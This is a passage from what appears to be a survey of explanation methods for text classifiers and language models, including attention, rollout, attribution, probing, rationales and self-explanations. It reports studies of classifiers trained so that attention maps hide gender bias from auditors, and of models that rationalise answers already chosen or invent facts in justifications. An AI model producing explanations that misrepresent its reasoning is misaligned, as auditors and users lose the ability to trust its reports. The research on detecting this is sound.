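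Pruthi and colleagues then showed heat maps from BiLSTMs to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and none when they saw the manipulated weights, although both networks relied on gender. They trusted the manipulated maps nearly as much as the original ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the accuracy figures alone show that a company could train a biased classifier whose attention maps look harmless to an auditor.

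### What carried over to transformers

A transformer encoder has no single row of weights to shuffle or erase, so the results for recurrent networks do not automatically apply to it. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that its participants used different networks and often tested only one or two tasks. They describe an experiment by Vashishth and colleagues in which changing the weights hardly affected a recurrent network classifying a single text, but clearly lowered performance in transformers and in tasks with a second text, such as translation. The harmless shuffling in the first studies may therefore reflect their networks and tasks more than attention in general.

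The problems that come from mixing carry over, and they are probably worse in BERT, which mixes information in every layer. Misleading attention also carries over, since Pruthi and colleagues produced it in BERT. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a certain word, gives a more recent example from language models. The average attention weight on the word's mention in the instruction was almost the same when the model used the word anyway (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012), so the weights at that point did not indicate whether the instruction had worked.

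Bibal and colleagues see promise in the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues and in supervised attention, where people mark the relevant words and training pushes the attention weights towards those marks. Supervised attention can improve accuracy and produce maps that people find convincing. But like the method of Pruthi and colleagues, it adds a term to the training objective, so a map that matches the marks is not by itself evidence that the network used the marked words.

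### The case for attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers were trying to make attention work as an explanation at all. In most papers in the debate, the goal was to find out which input words mattered most for a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, address exactly this question. Most of them take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle.

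The simplest such method is the gradient, but it measures only how sensitive the output is to a word. Suppose each word's vector is a single number, 0.1 for "thin" and 2 for "fantastic", and the output changes by 3 for each unit of "thin" and by 1 for each unit of "fantastic". The gradient ranks "thin" first, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.3 for "thin" and 2 for "fantastic", a better estimate of each word's contribution.

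Gradients can also be near zero when a network assigns its answer a probability close to 1, even for a word that was essential to that answer. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, therefore averages the gradients at several points between a neutral baseline, such as vectors of zeros, and the input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients themselves. Computing them takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Bibal and colleagues reply that an explanation from a part the network already has would still be useful, because nobody would need an additional tool. They also note that the debate led to methods that make attention more faithful.

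Bastings and colleagues later showed with their planted symbols, however, that choosing an attribution method does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, and they think attention is still worth studying to learn what individual heads do.

### Attention rollout

Other researchers kept the attention maps and tried to correct them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights in later layers back to the input words. For each layer, it averages the maps of all heads into one matrix W. It then averages W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to represent the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all layers:

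A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

For example, an encoder with two layers might process a text of two words. Each row of the table corresponds to the position that receives the information.

| | Row for position 1 | Row for position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, attention weights | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| First layer, averaged with the identity | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Second layer, attention weights | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
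| Second layer, averaged with the identity | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Rollout (second layer × first layer) | 0.465, 0.535 | 0.375, 0.625 |

In the second layer, position 1 gives position 2 a weight of 0.90, so the second word appears to dominate in a heat map. Rollout gives that word a share of only 0.535. Its information can move to position 1 in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, or stay at position 2 in the first layer and move to position 1 in the second, which contributes 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. The rest comes from the first word, partly because position 2 already held some information from that word by the second layer.

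The result depends heavily on the assumption that the residual connection supplies exactly half. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it supplies far more in BERT-base. If it supplied 80% in the example, the second word's share would drop from 0.535 to 0.29, and the first word would be more important. Rollout also treats all heads as equally important and ignores the feed-forward network and the lengths of the value vectors.

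Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the final position. In the example, up to 0.85 can flow from either word to position 1 (0.55 + 0.30 for the first word and 0.40 + 0.45 for the second), so attention flow ranks them equally. The method is also slow because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

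They tested rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the output. In the last layer, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the attention weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with attention flow. The improvement almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. In that test, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

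Researchers still use rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a transformer that predicts a number, but treats the results as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's vectors change.

### Decomposing whole layers

*GlobEnc* (2022) extends the calculation by Kobayashi and colleagues to include the second rescaling, at the end of the layer, and combines the layers by rollout. The two rescaling steps counteract each other, so including only one can distort the result. This version matched gradient-based scores more closely than versions that covered less of the layer.

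Lengths alone still cannot show whether two contributions cancel out. Suppose a vector has a single number, and two tokens contribute 5 and −2 to it, for a total of 3. Measured by length, the second token gets 2/7 of the credit, although it lowered the total. ALTI, another method from 2022, measures how close each contribution is to the total, and would give the second token no credit here. It also uses rollout to combine the layers.

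DecompX (2023) keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position. It carries these vectors through the layers to the classification head without using rollout, and it includes an approximation of the feed-forward network. This gives each word a score for each label. The score can be negative, so "thin" in the example review could count against "positive", which neither an attention map nor rollout can show.

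Value zeroing, also from 2023, uses an experiment instead of a decomposition. It sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer, leaves the attention weights as they are, and measures how much the vectors at the other positions change. This measurement includes the effect of the feed-forward network without approximation. But it requires a separate run for each token, and the scores for single layers still have to be combined by a method such as rollout.

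### Working backwards from the label

Relevance propagation takes the score of one label, such as "positive", and distributes it backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score it receives among its inputs according to how much each contributed, until the whole score has reached the input words. Different parts of a network need different rules for this division.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) applies the idea to attention maps. It calculates the relevance of each attention weight, multiplies it by the gradient of the chosen label's score, and removes the negative values. It then averages over the heads and combines the layers much as rollout does. Because it starts from a label, it can produce different maps for "positive" and "negative", while rollout gives the same map for both. AttnLRP (2024) carries the score back to the input tokens.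 It adds rules for softmax and for the multiplications inside an attention head, so that relevance also passes through the computation of the attention weights.

### How the corrected maps score

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compared many of these methods. Their test removes the token with the largest score. If that score was positive, the model's confidence in its answer should fall, and the explanation counts as a violation if confidence rises instead. For example, a heat map for a positive review might give the highest weight to "thin". Removing that word would probably make the classifier more confident, because "thin" had counted against the label.

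The table shows their average results for two transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the deletion measures, for which high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

| Method | Violations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 | 0.150 |
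| Weights × vector lengths, last layer | 42.3% | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Gradient × input | 50.1% | 0.090 | 0.159 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| Relevance, last layer | 46.1% | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 26.5% | 0.194 | 0.123 |
| Weights × gradient, all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 | 0.093 |

The attention weights identified tokens that affected the answer, but the top token counted against the answer almost as often as a random one did. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token counts for or against the answer. Even if they were never meant to show this, most people who see a highlighted word will assume that it supports the answer. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The network labels the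 review negative, and the attention weights don't show that the praise counted against that label.

Rollout did worse than the uncorrected attention weights on both deletion measures. Its rank correlation with the effects of removing tokens was 0.105, compared with 0.360 for the weights. Abnar and Zuidema found the reverse on their small encoder, but their task usually depends on a single noun and their network has only six layers, so their result may be weak evidence about larger models.

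The results also complicate the argument of Bastings and Filippova. On recurrent and convolutional networks, integrated gradients beat the attention weights, with a comprehensiveness of 0.370 against 0.248. On the two transformers, integrated gradients scored slightly lower than the attention weights on that measure. The best method on the transformers multiplies the attention weights by gradients in every layer, so it uses attention, but the gradients determine which weights matter for the answer and in which direction.

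Both transformers process images as well as text, and the ranking could differ for a text encoder such as BERT or ModernBERT. Rollout also averages attention across the heads in each layer, so it would hide differences between heads like those that Khan and colleagues measured in their ModernBERT-based model.

### A ranking without a reason

Even a perfect attribution method would only measure how much each word counted. Bastings and Filippova point out that a set of scores for single words is an explanation in a very narrow sense. Suppose a method gives "fantastic" a score of 0.6, "but" 0.1 and "thin" −0.2 in "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic". Two classifiers could receive these same scores even though one adds up fixed values for each word and the other has learned that whatever comes before "but" matters less. If someone swaps the two clauses, the first classifier will still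 label the review positive, while the second may label it negative.

Some methods also score pairs of words, which could reveal that "but" and "thin" interact in the second classifier. But the score is only a number, so someone would have to test more sentences to learn that the classifier discounts the clause before "but".

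## Plots of an encoder's output vectors and attempts to put them into words

Attribution scores and attention maps highlight input words, while other explanations start from the encoder's output. BERT-base returns a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and a classifier uses one of these vectors as a summary. The output layer from BERT's original training can also assign each vocabulary token a probability of filling a masked position. People plot the vectors as points, list the sentences that score highest on one of the 768 numbers, or read the most probable tokens for a masked position.

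### Reducing 768 dimensions to two

A two-dimensional plot can show only two numbers per vector. PCA, the oldest of the common methods, finds the two directions along which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. If sentiment varies along a third direction, positive and negative reviews overlap in the plot even though the full vectors separate them. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours instead.

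For every pair of points, t-SNE computes how strongly point i counts point j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between two of the original vectors, σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches, and the sum runs over all other points. The method then moves the points in the plot until their neighbour relations resemble the original ones.

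*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. For example, suppose that sentences in the same cluster are 1 apart and sentences in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.76, which are nearly equal, but t-SNE can still draw two distinct clusters. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot place one point far away from all the others, however extreme an outlier it is. In one experiment, adding a single point in the middle of the data destroyed two real clusters in the plot.

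Rerunning a non-linear projection is not enough to check whether its plot is reliable. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change between runs on some datasets, while on others the plots are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret them.

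### One number can dominate similarity

Comparing the full vectors avoids the distortions of a plot. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. But a single large number in each vector can determine the result. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, which drops to 0 if the first number is removed from each.

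Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one of the 768 dimensions in layer 11 of BERT contributed 88% of the average similarity between random tokens. After they removed that dimension, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones, so a different set of token pairs now looked similar. They got similar results with ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which t-SNE uses, so a single dimension may also shape t-SNE plots.

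Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity were generally not the ones that changed the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in the last layer. A simple correction is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which makes the similarities agree better with people's judgments of which words are alike.

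### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined a method for interpreting a neuron, their term for one of the 768 numbers in a summary vector. A researcher finds the sentences that give the neuron its highest values and looks for something they have in common. They used BERT-base without fine-tuning to compute the summary vectors of 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

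The top sentences for neuron 221 among the Quora questions asked what a particular song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked only at Quora would have concluded that the neuron responds to questions about songs.

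To find out how common this is, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences, without revealing how the sentences had been chosen. The sentences were the top ten for a neuron in 25 sets, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers) in 33, and chosen at random in 29. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random ones. Since random directions did as well as neurons, a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything in particular. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

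Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the arrangement of the vectors. A UMAP plot showed the four datasets as separate clusters, and a linear classifier using the full vectors could also tell most of the datasets apart, so the clusters were not an artifact of the plot. Within each dataset's region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic or a form, and they differ from one dataset to another. The annotators' imagination also contributed, since one of them found 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

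Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons in language models, drew its examples from a varied collection of texts for this reason, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reacts most strongly in one kind of text.

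### What the vectors contain and what the classifier uses

A plot of a sentiment classifier's summary vectors might show reviews of horror films as a separate cluster. If the cluster is real, the vectors contain information about genre. But the classifier may not use that information, because its classification head can assign zero weight to the directions that distinguish these reviews from others.

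Guesses for a masked word have a similar weakness. If someone masks the last word of "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic", BERT may predict "good" or "superb". The classifier read the sentence with "fantastic" in it and computed its label from the summary vector, not from these guesses, so they don't show that it chose "positive" because praise was likely after "but". Fine-tuning also changed the classifier's weights, so the original BERT's guesses come from a somewhat different network.

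Researchers can test what a vector contains more precisely with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe uses all 768 numbers, and its accuracy can be measured on new examples, so the result does not depend on how someone reads a plot. But like a plot, a probe does not show whether the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In an experiment described in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes were about equally accurate whether or not a network needed the property for its task.

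Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information in its final vectors by removing some of it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes trained on what remained until none did better than always choosing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict the word at each position, and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Before the removal, BERT was right 94% of the time when the words were visible.

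| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common answer | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
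| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT clearly used parts of speech to predict words. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the words were unmasked. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it only in earlier layers. When they masked the words, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so BERT may use it a little in that case. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions ruins word prediction. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property affected word prediction.

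Recent experiments on other transformers had similar results. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three properties from small models trained on sequences of brackets, but only one of those properties affected the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma 2. They split the activations into thousands of features and made two rankings, one by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing 23 features that ranked high in both changed the model's true-or-false answer in 10.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1.0% for random features.

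### Classifiers that select their own evidence

Another approach builds the explanation into the classifier. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, called the rationale, and a predictor sees only those words. Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. Training minimizes

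cost = (prediction − correct rating)² + λ₁ × selected words + λ₂ × switches

A switch is a change from an unselected word to a selected one or the reverse. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter. In the example review, selecting "the acting is fantastic" involves four words and one switch, while selecting "thin" and "fantastic" involves two words and three switches.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. When the networks predicted the rating for appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% of the words with the highest attention weights. Their networks were recurrent, but the same design works with encoders such as BERT.

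The predictor cannot use words it never receives, which is a stronger guarantee than a heat map gives. But the selector reads the whole text and can signal the answer through the words it selects. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* where the rationale for a positive beer review was a single full stop. If the selector tends to pick a full stop in positive reviews and something else in negative ones, the predictor can learn this code. The full stop then faithfully shows what the predictor used, but the selector's reasons for the rating remain hidden. To counter this, they trained a third network to find meaningless selections that mislead the predictor, and taught the predictor to treat these as uninformative. Even when this works, the method produces a new classifier with rationales rather than explaining a BERT classifier already in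 use.

### Letting a second model do the writing

When a network cannot explain its output in words, a separate model can write the explanation. In an early example, *Rationalization* (2017), researchers trained a translation network to put another system's actions into sentences. They scored it by whether its sentences followed the same rule as the reference sentences for the situation. This score measures whether an explanation suits the situation, so a network could score well without any information about how the other system chose its action.

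Giving the second model the encoder's vector provides that kind of information, at least in principle. Researchers have mostly done this to study privacy, reconstructing a text from its embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text. In a method called vec2text, one network proposes a text, and another repeatedly revises it by comparing its embedding with the target embedding. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. Vec2text needs about 5 million training examples for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that needs no separate training for each encoder and recovered sensitive information from company emails at a rate above 80%. *ctELM* (2026) cites work that recovered text from BERT's vectors for individual tokens.

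If such a method returns "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic", this shows that the vector preserves the review, but not why the classifier labelled it positive. The result also makes the success of probes less surprising, since a vector that preserves nearly the whole text preserves most of its properties, whether or not the classifier uses them. If the vector has lost a word, the second model may fill the gap with a plausible one. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text and back, have the same problem.

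### Models that attend in both directions and write

BERT attends in both directions and was not trained to write, and either difference from a chat model could affect whether it can explain itself. Diffusion language models help separate the two. A model such as LLaDA starts its answer as a row of masked positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats the process for the rest. As in BERT, every position can draw on every other. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Attention in both directions therefore does not prevent a network from writing an explanation, but BERT lacks the training to write one.

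However, a model that can write an explanation does not necessarily write a faithful one. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA 500 factual claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification for each. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, the model reached its verdict within the first few steps and filled in most of the justification afterwards. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the justification was filled in reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%.

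Devasier also fixed a wrong verdict in advance and had the model write the justification. Another language model classified 56% of the justifications as defending the wrong verdict, through faulty logic, invented facts or other errors, and the other 44% as contradicting it and supporting the correct answer. In the reverse test, the model had to fill in a verdict after a given justification. It was right 57.3% of the time with the justifications from the previous test and 97.1% of the time with ones written by people. So a justification can strongly affect the verdict when it comes first, but in a normal run the model has usually chosen the verdict before writing most of the justification.

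This pattern is common in diffusion models but not universal. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when each token became final as models solved mathematics problems. With room for 512 tokens, LLaDA fixed its answer before the typical reasoning token in 73.9% of responses, even though the reasoning appeared above the answer. With room for 1,024 tokens, only about 2% of the reasoning came after the answer. Dream, a model adapted from a left-to-right one, wrote little of its reasoning after the answer at any length. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found almost the opposite contrast. LLaDA wrote mostly from left to right, and Dream wrote more flexibly, so the task and settings probably matter as much as the model.

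In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) show that a model's settings can affect how much of its reasoning it writes before settling on an answer. Their model answered questions about images. On one test, when it wrote in blocks of 128 tokens, 89.4% of the space for its reasoning was still unwritten when its answer stopped changing. With blocks of 8 tokens, this fell to 1.7%, partly because the model cannot propose an answer until it reaches the last blocks. Still, the same model can produce an explanation before or after its answer, and the finished text looks the same.

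Sometimes an explanation placed below an answer helps to produce that answer. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked Google's diffusion model to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, then give its reasoning. The model's leading answer was 9 at first, but it worked out the square roots further down and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A left-to-right model could not have made this correction, because its answer would have been final before the reasoning began.

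The finished text can also omit a step that the model needed. In another task, Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence with certain occurrences of the digit 3 replaced by the word "Gold". The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers and only then replaced it, so the digit appeared in the intermediate drafts but not in the answer. Even so, when another model inferred facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its full responses, it did about as well as with Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with the same underlying design. That comparison is weaker evidence about two-way attention than it seems, because DiffusionGemma writes long responses in several blocks, and each new block can draw on earlier blocks but not change them.

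## Ways to ask a language model for an explanation

Most chat models write from left to right, so when an explanation appears below an answer, the model wrote the answer first. The table shows eight of the many forms of explanation people can ask for, with invented replies about the review "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic".

| Form | Request | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons after the answer | Is this review positive or negative? Answer, then explain why. | Positive. The praise for the acting outweighs the criticism of the plot. |
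| Chain of thought | Think step by step, then label the review. | A thin plot is a weakness. Fantastic acting is strong praise. Positive. |
| Decisive words | List the words without which nobody could tell the sentiment. | thin, fantastic |
| Score for every word | Rate each word from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). | The 0, plot 0, is 0, thin −0.5, but 0, the 0, acting 0.2, is 0, fantastic 0.9 |
| Blanked-out text | Replace the words that decide the sentiment with BLANK. | The plot is BLANK but the acting is BLANK. |
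| Minimal change | Change as little as possible so that you would answer "negative". | The plot is thin and the acting is wooden. |
| General rule | How do you label reviews that contain both praise and criticism? | I give more weight to whatever comes after "but". |
| Follow-up question | Would you still say "positive" if the plot were incoherent? | Yes, because the review ends with strong praise. |

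### What each reply claims

A language model writes all eight replies token by token, continuing the text so far. When it gives its reasons after the answer, that text already includes the label "positive".

According to the free-text reasons, the praise led to the label and outweighed the criticism. Changed reviews can test this, but only after someone decides what such a loose statement implies for each review. A chain of thought presents its steps as leading to the answer. To test that, one can alter a step and let the model continue from there. If a step is changed to describe the acting as dreadful and the label is still "positive", that step probably did not decide the label.

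When asked for a list of decisive words, the model copies words from the review. When asked for a blanked-out text, it copies the review but can replace any word with BLANK. Both replies imply that the label depends on the selected words, which can be tested by deleting them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* points out that a model could pass this test by blanking out the whole text, without telling the reader anything.

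Scores are more specific explanations because they imply how much each word contributed. But the model writes them as text, without removing any words to measure their effect, and they look like numbers a person would choose. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT scored every word in sentences from film reviews. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.7 different scores per sentence when it gave the scores before the label, and 5.7 when it gave them afterwards. When given examples with less rounded scores, such as 0.163 for "the", ChatGPT tended to reuse those scores for the same words.

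The minimal change implies that the model would label the new text negative and that no smaller change would be enough. Running the model on the new text tests the first claim, while testing the second requires a search for smaller changes. Even a successful change may explain little. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a model replaced "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" with "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The label changed, but the model had replaced all three criticisms, and any one of them might have been enough to make the original negative.

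A general rule applies to many other reviews, so it allows the most tests. If the model gives more weight to whatever comes after "but", it should label "The acting is fantastic but the plot is thin" negative. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) suggests another test. It trained a made-up word into a model as a signal to answer wrongly, then asked the model to describe its behaviour in a way that would cause the same behaviour if used as an instruction. Similarly, one could give the model the rule about "but" as an instruction in a new conversation and compare its labels with the original ones. If they match, the rule describes the model's behaviour well, though the model may arrive at its labels in some other way.

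How to test a follow-up answer depends on the question. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" and says the acting decided it. If a user asks, "Would you still say 'positive' if the plot were incoherent?", the answer is a prediction that anyone can check by running the model on the changed review. Asking "Are you sure the acting decided it?" only produces another explanation, which the model writes with the first one in its context.

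### Answer first or reasons first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls the two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. They correspond to two ways of splitting up the probability of the whole reply:

answer first: P(answer | review) × P(reasons | review, answer)

reasons first: P(reasons | review) × P(answer | review, reasons)

The vertical bar means "given". In the first line, the model writes the answer before the reasons, so the answer cannot depend on them. The reasons may still correctly describe what caused the answer.

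Chance may be part of the cause. Chat models usually sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 40%, it will answer "negative" in about 4 out of 10 runs and then explain that label. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, and so were the activations, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. Once sampling had picked an option and Shkolnikov had added it to the conversation, the models favoured that option about 99% of the time and defended it in their explanations.

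When a model gives its reasons before its answer, the answer can depend on the reasons, but the reasons can also justify an answer that was already determined. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction could change the answer. When the shift was towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support that answer, or wrote reasoning that didn't lead to it.

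The order may also affect which reasons the model gives, but the evidence is mixed. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models selected much the same passages as evidence for their answers whether the explanation came first or last. On average, 87% of the passages selected in either order were selected in both. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences when models answered a survey about affordable housing in the role of US residents. The models mentioned the distance to the planned housing 14 to 34 percentage points more often when they gave their reasons first.

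### How asking for reasons changes the answer

Huang and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT labelled 100 film-review sentences correctly with different requests:

| Request | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| Scores, then the label | 85% |
| Label, then the most important words | 83% |
| Most important words, then the label | 80% |

The two orders differ by only three sentences each time, which could be chance. The gap between the first and last rows is more convincing. Accuracy was also lower when ChatGPT gave the label before writing any explanation, probably because the prompt already asked for one. A request for an explanation can only leave the answer unaffected if it comes after the answer, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), where the model answers before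 it receives the instruction to explain.

Cai and colleagues separated the effect of the request from that of the written reasons. They compared each model's choices with those it made when the prompt asked for no reasons:

| Model | Different choice, with reasons afterwards | Different choice, with reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

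The first column reflects the request and the randomness of sampling, because the model had not written any reasons when it chose. For Qwen and Gemma, writing the reasons first clearly accounted for most of the changes. For Phi-4, the request and sampling may account for about two thirds of them.

Chain of thought became popular because it made answers more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggested that it helps most when a large model works on a hard problem with several steps. Judging sentiment usually doesn't take several steps. In *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), Vamvourellis and Mehta had three OpenAI models label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the models' F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, for the 2,262 sentences on which all human annotators agreed.

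| Model | Label only | Label, then reasons | Short reasons first | Long reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best without giving reasons. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before every reply, so even its "label only" answers came after some hidden reasoning.

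In some newer models, users can switch this reasoning on or off. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared both settings in seven such models. On long film reviews, reasoning changed the F1 score by between −0.9 and +2.1 points. When the models had to choose among 27 emotions, it helped six of the seven, by up to 16 points. Telling disappointment from sadness may require the weighing that a chain of thought provides. For clearly positive reviews, the chain of thought sometimes focused on a minor flaw, such as a weak subplot, and this occasionally changed the label.

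These results limit what one can learn by asking a model for an explanation. Suppose a company uses a chat model to label reviews without giving reasons, and an auditor runs the same reviews through the model but asks it to reason first. The auditor may get different labels, and even where the labels match, the reasons come from a different run. Huang and colleagues recommend treating one model with two different prompts as two different models.

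### A new conversation or the same one

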